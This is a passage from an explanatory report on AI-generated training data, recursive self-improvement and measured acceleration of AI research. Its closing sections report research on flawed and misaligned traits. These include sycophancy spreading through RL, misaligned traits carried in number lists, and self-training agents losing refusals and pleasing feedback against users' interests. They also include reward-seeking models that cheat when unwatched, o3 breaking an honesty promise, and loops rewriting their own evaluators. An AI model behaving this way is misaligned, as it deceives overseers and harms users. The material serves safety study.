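Training for three rounds with the improved models' data gave a result 2.1 points higher than a single run on the original model's data, but the uncertainty interval runs from −0.2 to 4.6, so the true benefit could be zero. The three rounds also used 57% more training steps. About three-quarters of the total gain came without data from improved models.

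This is one small model learning one narrow skill, and nobody trained it to write better programs. Training the challenger to write problems usually helps, as in R-Zero and TTCS. These results most likely mean that a model doesn't automatically get better at writing problems as it gets better at solving them, but that a loop can train both skills.

#### Tests of improved researcher agents

The best evidence on researcher agents comes from comparing generations of commercial models. Scores on PostTrainBench nearly tripled between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so newer models are better at training other models. But a whole company worked on each generation, and the scores don't show that data written by one model made the next a better researcher. *RSI-Env* (2026), which describes a test environment where agents train models and revise their own software, found that stronger outside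 agents did not consistently produce better results.

A cleaner test gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and the same budget, then compares what they produce. Without a shared starting point, a later improver may achieve larger gains only because the system it works on has become easier to improve. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of the 26 that claim that their improver got better, 23 report some related comparison, but only four ran this test.

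One of the four is on MetaRSI, which Chen and colleagues list among systems that modify data and training pipelines. Its updated improver added 7.2 points to a copy of a system, compared with 4.9 points for the original improver on an identical copy. In another, a model from the first round of improvement optimised workflows better than its predecessor. A third had mixed results.

These tests show that an improved system can sometimes be better at improving systems. None of the four appears to test whether a model retrained on its own generated problems designs better training data than its predecessor, so this premise still seems to lack a direct test for researcher agents. *The Frontier Must Grow* tests it directly for challengers, but the result is inconclusive.

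### Premise 4: the gains feed later rounds

Most closed loops soon stop improving. R-Zero peaked after three rounds at best, and DiagEvo peaked after five. *The Frontier Must Grow* used an interpreter to supply correct answers, and its model still gained 2.9 points in the third round, down from 5.0 in the second. The supply of useful problems was also shrinking. The model mispredicted 84% to 93% of the programs it wrote in the first round, but only 47% to 54% by the third.

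Scores can keep rising simply because the training set keeps growing. In the control experiment, they also rose as the original model wrote more programs. In a more suggestive example from *RSI-Env*, an agent scored 82% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, then raised its score to 85% by revising its own harness. The revised system wrote 48 training examples, and training on them raised the score to 88%. This doesn't show that the second gain required the new harness. Testing that would require training the same model on examples written by the original system.

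Some apparent progress is due to chance. Many loops keep any change that raises a score on a fixed set of tests, so they can replace a better version with a worse one that scored well by luck. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) shows how a loop with this rule can lose its early gains in later rounds. Chen and colleagues calculate how often a loop would accept changes by luck alone. If it tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and the errors in its scores are independent, it will still accept about four on average. AIDE² accepted seven of 99, so its results on separate benchmarks are better evidence of progress than the number of accepted changes. Only 20 of the 90 studies in the audit repeated the whole loop and tested the results, so it is unclear how many of the others relied on a single lucky run.

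A deeper objection is that once models surpass the people whose work they learn from, there is nothing better to copy. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls this the human-quality ceiling. Today, developers can improve training data by filtering human writing, paying experts for demonstrations or asking models to rebuild software that people made. Above the ceiling, AI has to create higher-quality data from scratch, for example by spending a long time on each demonstration.

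The same article describes a second problem, which it calls the paradigm tax. Models understand the transformer well partly because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. If an AI system invents a replacement, that writing won't exist for it. A few papers by the inventor wouldn't be enough, because current models need many varied examples to learn a concept. The system would have to write those examples too, or find a way to learn from fewer.

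Forethought expects both kinds of extra work to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 10, 8 and 6.4 months. If the extra work makes every step 50% longer, they take 15, 12 and 9.6 months, and each is still shorter than the last. The argument depends on that percentage staying about the same. If it grew from 50% to 100% and then 160%, the steps would take 15, 16 and about 16.6 months, and progress would slow down.

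Forethought argues that the handicap would be stable because every new level and every new technique starts without human examples. That is plausible, but no experiment has tested it. The example also assumes that progress would accelerate without the handicap, which is a separate claim. In current loops, gains can accumulate over several rounds, especially with a reliable outside check, but the results don't yet establish that early gains cause later ones.

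### Premise 5: AI can supply the goals and verifiers

Pickering objects mainly to this premise. In an April 2026 essay, he accepts that AI systems speed up development by writing training data, debugging code and helping evaluate new models. But he argues that people choose the objectives, design the training process and check the results, so the system doesn't decide what to learn or whether its answers are true. He calls this "assisted optimization" because, in his view, it improves the material people use to train a model without giving the model any ability to direct its own learning.

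The essay adds two claims about why this will last. The first is that models trained on their own output drift away from reality unless people keep supplying good data. The second is that a system trained on language alone can't discover how the world works, because language only describes the world.

Both claims are stronger against closed loops, where nothing outside the model corrects its mistakes, than against loops with an outside signal. The *Nature* study of model collapse that Pickering cites concerns indiscriminate training on generated data, not training on answers that an interpreter or a document supplies.

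Pickering also says that current systems don't initiate experiments or control their own training loops. That is no longer true of all systems. On PostTrainBench, agents run all of post-training themselves, though people still set the target and the rules.

Whether the need for human goals matters depends on how much independence recursive self-improvement requires. This need counts against full autonomy but doesn't rule out feedback from one improvement to the next. Even a Gödel machine receives its goal from people, and choosing a goal once is different from helping with every improvement.

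Verifiers are a harder problem because a self-improvement loop needs them in every round. Agents can already write some verifiers, as in AutoDataBench, but people wrote the criteria that the AI judge used to check the agents' tasks for defects.

A model that gets better at solving problems doesn't necessarily get better at judging solutions, either. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training models to solve problems brought no corresponding improvement in judging, although models trained only to judge their own solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. A developer can train the model to judge as well, but then needs a reliable way to check whether its judgements are correct.

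Forethought is more optimistic because it argues that setting a difficult challenge and checking the answer is easier than solving it. This is true of much software and mathematics, but less clearly true of deciding which research question is worth pursuing. Forethought itself notes that far less data demonstrates good research judgement than good code.

Another difficulty is that when a system can revise its own verifier, its score may rise only because the marking has become easier. Chen and colleagues found 14 studies in which the system changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of them reported no fixed outside standard for those changes. AI can therefore write some of the checks, but people still supply most of the standards for judging them.

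### Three readings of "a step toward"

The readings need different premises, so someone can accept one and reject another.

| Premise | An instance of it | A necessary part of it | Evidence that it is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data is a main driver | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| AI produces useful data with little human work | AI must write the data, but people may help | Not needed | Needed |
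| Better models produce better data | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Gains feed later rounds | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| AI supplies goals and verifiers | Needed only if the definition demands full autonomy | Not needed | Needed for verifiers, and for goals if the definition demands full autonomy |

Under the strict standard in the survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a curriculum loop counts as recursive self-improvement only if the changed process makes the next improvement better than an unchanged process would. The loop in *The Frontier Must Grow* has a recursive structure, since each model chooses data for the next, but *The Frontier Must Grow* doesn't show a clear benefit from that structure or show that improvement gets faster. The same is true of most curriculum loops, so Wei and colleagues' phrase "a related direction" describes them more accurately than "recursive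 self-improvement" does. Pickering reaches a similar conclusion because people still play a role, but that is decisive only under a definition that requires full autonomy, such as Anthropic's.

On one reading, generating training data is **a necessary part** of recursive self-improvement. This reading is closest to what Luo and Meng and their colleagues mean. Meng and colleagues define recursive self-improvement as repeatedly turning evidence about a model's failures into a better model, and designing training data is one of the main ways to do that. The reading holds only if data is important and humans can't supply enough of it, but it doesn't depend on today's loops working well.

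Generating training data isn't strictly necessary for recursive self-improvement. AIDE² improved a research agent by rewriting its code, with no training data. Forethought expects AI researchers to find learning algorithms that need much less data, which would reduce the amount a self-improvement loop has to generate. But in the same article, Forethought expects progress to depend on raising the quality of data, and people could contribute little once the data had to be better than humans can produce. For systems that learn roughly as today's language models do, automated data generation would be very hard to avoid. This reading is the best supported of the three, and Pickering's argument doesn't contradict it.

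**Evidence that recursive self-improvement is near.** This reading needs the most support, because one missing capability could hold up the whole process. The case for it rests largely on how fast agents are improving, as the PostTrainBench scores show. That case would be stronger if the gains came from models improving their successors in a loop, rather than from everything an AI company does between one model and the next.

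Millidge drew the opposite conclusion from the importance of data. If developers must pay experts to demonstrate each skill, models still lack people's general ability to learn, and that suggested a longer wait. Automated task writing weakens part of this argument because it could make teaching each skill much cheaper. But it doesn't give models that general ability, and a model that needs thousands of practice problems for every new skill will also need them for the skills involved in AI research.

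Stronger evidence would come from a series of the matched tests that Chen and colleagues recommend. In each, a newly trained model and its predecessor would design data for the same starting model on the same budget. If the newer model's data produced better results each time, and by a growing margin, data generation would be contributing to recursive self-improvement in the full sense.

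## What automating AI research in this way would change

Designing training data is only one of the jobs in AI research. If agents took it over completely, progress would still depend on how fast everything else got done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company's researchers use AI agents, divides the work into six phases, using a scheme from Epoch AI:

- Decide: choose what to work on and where to put resources.
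- Design: develop research ideas and plan the engineering.
- Build: write code and assemble datasets.
- Run: carry out training runs and tests, and keep the hardware working.
- Analyze: interpret experiments and study how models behave.
- Communicate: report findings and decisions.

A curriculum loop does the dataset half of "build" and, by diagnosing a model's failures, a little of "analyze". People still choose the research direction. Researchers also need computing power, or compute, to test almost any idea, but it isn't on the list because it is an input rather than an activity.

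### How much faster data work would help

A formula from computing, known as Amdahl's law, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process. If data work takes a share *s* of the total time and becomes *k* times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Suppose data work is 30% of the effort and becomes ten times faster. The other 70% takes as long as before and the data work shrinks to 3%, so the whole takes 73% of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.37. If data work became instant, the speed-up would be 1.43. The 30% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

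| Share of the effort | Ten times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10.00 |

Most of the benefit comes early. After the tenfold improvement in the 30% case, data work takes up only about 4% of the remaining time, so improving it further helps very little. Large speed-ups require automating nearly all of the research work.

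The formula assumes that the parts happen in sequence and that the amount of work stays the same. In practice, a data team works alongside other teams, so speeding it up might not help if everyone is waiting for something else. It could also help more than the formula predicts, because if training tasks were easier to produce, a developer might use far more of them and get a better model from the same training run.

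A human-made task typically costs $200 to $2,000, and training on it takes about $2,400 of compute. If the tasks became free, the total cost per task would fall by 8% to 45%, which is a worthwhile saving, but the cost of compute would remain.

Anthropic has already reached this kind of limit, because its engineers now merge so much AI-written code that human review has become a bottleneck. In response, the company now has Claude review every proposed change as well. When it ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

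### How far companies have automated the other parts

Writing code is the most automated part of AI research. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, calculates that the increase would still imply that researchers' output more than doubled, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

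Staff estimates are also hard to interpret. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its model Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a May 2026 review, METR concluded that another Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the survey was small and people answer such questions inaccurately.

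Models are also good at running well-defined experiments. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so these results don't mean that real training runs became 52 times faster. The comparisons between models and with a person are more informative.

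Anthropic's most ambitious example is a complete research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured success on a scale from 0%, the weak model's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two people working for about a week reached 23%. A team of Claude agents reached 97% after 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents devised every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

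Choosing what to do next is harder to automate, and harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen badly, then asked various models what they would have done instead. A judging model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

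OpenAI's figures have a similar pattern. By mid-August 2026, its research organization was using 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work, but high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Researchers also had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

In November, OpenAI published a follow-up subtitled *The jagged frontier*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated how often agents finished research tasks without human help:

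| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. By the logic of Amdahl's law, the tasks that agents still fail will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

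Neither company has said much about AI-written training tasks. OpenAI's September account puts datasets in the same phase as code and singles out technical help and monitoring runs as growing uses. Anthropic's essay covers code, experiments and judgment but gives no figure for data work. The best public evidence from a large company is still Meta's Autodata, a research project that doesn't show how much of Meta's ordinary training data comes from agents. Readers therefore can't tell what share of the current acceleration comes from the loops described here.

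### METR's measurement of Anthropic's progress

More code and experiments don't necessarily produce better models faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models are improving faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

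The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it had risen since March 2024. The comparison included models that Anthropic had never released, which matters because a model can help with research long before the public sees it.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
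|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be unsurprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the alternative analyses fit the data about as well as the main one, so the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 better reflects what the benchmarks alone can establish. An unusually slow period before October 2025 would make the later progress look faster than it was. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which may be a poor guide to more open-ended work.

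METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for most of the extra speed, perhaps 80%. Taken literally, that would mean AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try many more of them, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

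A new kind of model can also make benchmark scores rise faster. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of the four measures it examined, and the best-fitting explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Reasoning models first appeared during METR's comparison period, so they can't easily explain all of a later acceleration. But their effect on scores means that faster progress alone isn't enough to identify AI research assistants as the cause.

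Much of the case for METR's conclusion isn't public. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers go faster. The arrangement let METR disclose that the redactions were important, which most outside reviewers could not do, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment on the central question.

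Whether the speed-up is slightly below or slightly above a factor of two matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. In a public document in August, Anthropic said the speed-up had not reached a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

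### Whether the acceleration would feed on itself

A doubled pace of progress is not in itself an intelligence explosion, because feedback could produce that doubling and then no further increase, as in the earlier model of successive gains. METR's estimate is consistent with both that outcome and the early part of a continuing acceleration. We can only distinguish the two with later measurements.

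Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what would happen once AI did all AI research. If AI software became twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers. Progress would then speed up as long as the next doubling needed less than twice as much research as the last.

If the first doubling takes 12 months and each one needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 9 months and the third 6.75. If each needs 2.5 times as much, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the work. Forethought considers an explosion plausible, but it is difficult to measure how quickly research gets harder.

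In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate how long people without AI would need to get from one milestone in AI progress to the next, then divide by how much AI is speeding up research at that point. If a step would take people ten years and AI makes research 25 times faster, the step takes about five months. In the scenario, AI overtakes the best human programmers in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of the year. Both the human-only times and the speedups rest largely on judgment, and an error in an early step shifts all the later dates.

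Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts METR's estimate several months ahead of that scenario. But the scenario's multiplier applies to progress in algorithms, while METR's applies to overall capability, which also depends on training compute.

#### From faster models to faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that this difference makes METR's result more striking than it looks. The argument uses effective compute, which combines hardware and software in one number. For example, a model trained with twice the compute, using algorithms that need half as much compute for the same performance, has four times the effective compute (METR, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, 2025).

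Cotra's reasoning goes as follows:

1. Training compute is still growing at its old rate, so software must supply all the extra progress. If hardware and software used to contribute equally, software now has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Finding better software takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, in a standard economic formula, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making it two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour.
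3. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff voted with emoji reactions and estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times on average. Cotra notes the agreement, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra writes that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

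#### The objection from limited compute

The second step hides the main disagreement. The square-root formula lets extra labour make up for scarce compute without any limit. Amdahl's law doesn't allow this, because an experiment that needs a week on a thousand chips still needs it however quickly someone wrote the code. The table compares the two when labour and experiments each account for half of the research process and compute stays fixed:

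| Researchers' speed-up | Research speed-up, Amdahl's law | Research speed-up, square-root formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times |

If the first formula is right, automating research gives a single boost, after which further progress requires more chips. If the second is closer to right, an explosion could happen on existing hardware. The truth is probably somewhere between the two and may change over time. Better researchers save compute by choosing better experiments and learning more from small ones, but the value of some ideas only becomes clear at full scale.

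Tom Davidson of Forethought has given a further reply to the objection. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. This helps most when researchers can learn what they need from a model of a given ability. It helps less if they have to test each idea on the newest and largest model, because developers tend to use efficiency gains to make those models more capable.

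The measurements so far don't settle the matter. By Cotra's reasoning, doubling overall progress requires software to improve about two to three times as fast, which is at or above the ceiling in the first column. If METR is right about the doubling, either compute accounted for less than half of the old research process or labour can partly replace compute. But researchers who skipped experiments for lack of time may have been short of labour, and as agents remove that shortage, more experiments will compete for the same chips. OpenAI expects compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is relevant expert judgment, but Anthropic redacted the supporting details.

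Automated data design needs compute at every stage. A researcher agent tests its data by training a model on it, and SOAR used 6 to 15 processor-hours for each problem it saved. A faster agent wouldn't shorten those training runs. A way to predict a task's usefulness without a full training run might therefore speed up the loop more than a better problem writer would.

### Forecasts

Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's essay, has forecast that AI will probably be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, under human supervision, by March 2028. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

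These forecasts concern only who does the research, and they should have wide margins of error. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's central estimate. His forecast was too low, which shows how poorly even close observers could predict the next twelve months. Extending a trend through 2027 assumes that agents will learn to choose research directions as readily as they learned to write code.

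### Open-ended work and slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that faster research would transform the world at the same speed. They expect AI to be transformative and take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. But they argue that the speed at which people and organizations can change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet.

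Anthropic partly agrees, acknowledging in its essay that greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election, and that such delays will set the pace of change for most people. The remaining disagreement is partly about how much these delays matter. A company could accelerate its own research for years before hospitals or governments had changed much. Its models could create serious risks in that time, even though slow institutions would delay many of the benefits.

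Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This gap bears more directly on research, because deciding which problem to study or when to abandon an approach has no checkable answer. Anthropic replies that most progress comes from many small improvements, which agents can already test, and that models may eventually acquire judgment, as they have other skills they once lacked.

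Curriculum loops could widen the gap between models' stronger and weaker skills, because they would produce the most new training data for mathematics and code, where models are already strong. To automate the rest of AI research in the same way, developers would need training tasks that teach research judgment and a reliable way to score it. The quickest way is to check whether an experiment improved a benchmark, but a good research decision may take months to show results, and by then the model that made it may be obsolete.

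## How flaws and unwanted aims can carry over between rounds

A curriculum loop passes skills from one round to the next, and it can also pass on habits and aims without anyone choosing them. Suppose a model has a slight tendency to flatter users or to look for ways around a test. If that model writes its successor's training data, the tendency can shape the data. If the tendency also helps the successor earn reward, training strengthens it, and the successor then writes the next batch of data.

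When wrong pseudo-labels build up in a closed loop, they make the model worse at mathematics, and a test with known answers will reveal the decline. The same test may not reveal an unwanted aim, because a model with one may score as well as before, or better.

### How training strengthens traits it does not reward

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, along with anything else those answers happen to have in common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that is visible in the text of an answer, the equation is:

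change in trait level = covariance of *ω* and *s*

Here *s* measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and *ω* is the answer's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. The trait spreads when the answers that show it gain probability on average, whether or not the trait affected the reward.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and one update makes those answers 10% more likely on average, raising their share to 22%. If flattering answers keep the same advantage over the others, ten such updates raise the share to about 46%.

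In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues rewarded answers only for quality. A trait became more common if it tended to accompany good answers and rarer if it tended to accompany poor ones. A trait that no answer showed could not spread, so which traits spread depends on the starting model as well as the reward.

They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Over 100 updates, the equation closely matched the measured change in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model. Calculating *ω* requires the model from after the update, so the equation can show which traits a run is strengthening but can't predict what a new run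 will do.

A more extreme experiment removed the outside reward. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a 2-billion-weight Qwen model answer 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, and give each answer a reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria. Zhong then used GRPO to train the model on those rewards. Zhong repeated this for 60 runs from the same starting model, using one wording to request the reward in half the runs and another wording in the rest.

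All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. One model became a party loyalist, another wrote hyphenated nonsense, and another learned to call its own answers complete and worth full marks. The original model always identified itself as Qwen, while trained versions gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Many claimed to have feelings, though some of those models had started saying yes to almost any question.

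Zhong calls this a toy project, and R-Zero's mathematics questions leave a model much less room to drift than questions about its own nature do. But runs that used the same wording began with the same model and received the same prompts in the same order, so chance differences early in training were enough to send them in different directions. A developer who ran such a loop once would have had little basis for predicting the resulting personality.

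Both experiments covered single training runs. A curriculum loop adds a challenger, which could strengthen the trait by writing more tasks that reward it, or weaken the trait if new tasks stop rewarding it. Both possibilities are inferences from how the loops work.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer might expect to catch an unwanted trait by reading the data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case where that would fail, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment, which goes as follows:

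1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter removes any response that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining responses. The student never sees the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

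A student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model often names the teacher's favourite animal as its own. Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher could also pass on misaligned behaviour, and that code and written reasoning could carry traits too.

Cloud and colleagues did not find this effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. When the two start from the same weights, a change that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also tends to make the rest of its behaviour more like the teacher's. The same numbers have no such connection to the trait in a different network.

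Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on how the student is trained. They used LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. When the teacher loved wolves, the share of a Qwen student's answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at the add-on size with the strongest effect, but only to 10.3% with the largest add-on they report. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

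It also depended on the wording around the question. The 50.4% came from tests that opened, like the training examples, with a standard instruction telling the model it was Qwen. Without that instruction, the figure was 12.9%.

They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of one training method. That seems right for the open models they tested. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, where the conclusion is less certain because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Although fragile, the effect can be strong. With a different standard instruction in both training and testing, up to 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves.

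Curriculum loops often meet the condition about starting models, since R-Zero, SOAR and TTCS all begin with two copies of one model. But in those systems the solver trains on its own attempts and doesn't learn to imitate the challenger's text, so probably little carries over this way.

Loops that fine-tune on generated answers are more likely to carry over flaws and unwanted aims. STaR, for example, restarts each round from the original model, but Subliminal learning suggests that a later version's written reasoning could still pass on a trait that version had acquired, because the two share a starting point. When Claude writes examples for a Qwen model, as in RSIBench-Data, this hidden transfer should not happen because the models have different starting points, although the student can still copy attitudes that are plainly visible in the text.

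### Safety losses in self-training systems

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about self-improving systems. It uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways, and it measures the safety of several existing systems before and after training.

One of the systems Shao and colleagues tested was Absolute Zero, in which a Qwen model writes coding tasks and solves them. All the trained versions they tested, with 7 or 14 billion weights, did worse on tests of whether a model responds safely to harmful requests. To see when this happened, they reran the training of two 7-billion-weight models for 200 steps and tested them every ten. Safety declined gradually as training went on.

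SEAgent, which operates a computer, is closer to a full curriculum loop because it builds new tasks around its recent failures. After this training, it carried out harmful or biased instructions that it had previously refused, and it stopped avoiding phishing websites.

Nothing in these loops rewarded unsafe behaviour. The models probably became less safe because nothing rewarded safe behaviour either, so training on other tasks weakened it. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, so comparing a model before and after the loop can't show how much of the loss came from the tasks being self-generated. Training on the same number of human-written coding tasks would help separate the two effects. The practical problem is the same either way, but a model that trains for many rounds without people involved has more time to lose its safeguards before anyone notices.

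Flaws can also persist without any change to a model's weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on a 480-billion-weight Qwen model, summarise lessons from its past work and consult them later. After three rounds, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%, and the share of such requests that succeeded had risen from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In another test, the researchers gave leading models records of past cases and the feedback each had received. More than 60% of the time, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good feedback, even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. When a user had been shot, one medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Because the researchers wrote the records themselves, the result shows that models can fail in this way but not how often they would in normal use.

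Before these tests, Zhao and colleagues, who built Absolute Zero, had noticed that the Llama-3.1-8B version's reasoning included an aim of outsmarting intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans" while it was writing a task. They called this an "uh-oh moment" and recommended further work on safety.

The passage is weak evidence of a hostile aim. Absolute Zero rewards its challenger for tasks that the solver usually fails, so reasoning about how to confuse the reader is close to its assigned task. Base models are also trained on a lot of fiction about machines that look down on people. The decline that Shao and colleagues measured in the Qwen versions matters more, because it concerns what the models did.

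### Models that aim to please the grader

A further worry is that training gives a model a new aim of satisfying whatever is grading it, which researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model can hack its reward without knowing that a grader exists, whereas a reward-seeker works out what will score well and acts on that. It might decline to cheat on a coding test only because it expects the grader to notice. Its behaviour would then look perfect, but it would lose its reason not to cheat once nobody was checking.

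This makes reward-seeking hard to detect, since a model that cares about the task and one that cares about the grade usually act alike. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. It writes a second set with the preferences swapped.
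2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model being tested on each set.
3. Both copies do the same tasks. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will behave differently, and the size of the difference measures reward-seeking.

They first tried this method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it identified the right authority each time on short programming tasks. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete the work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did so.

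| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

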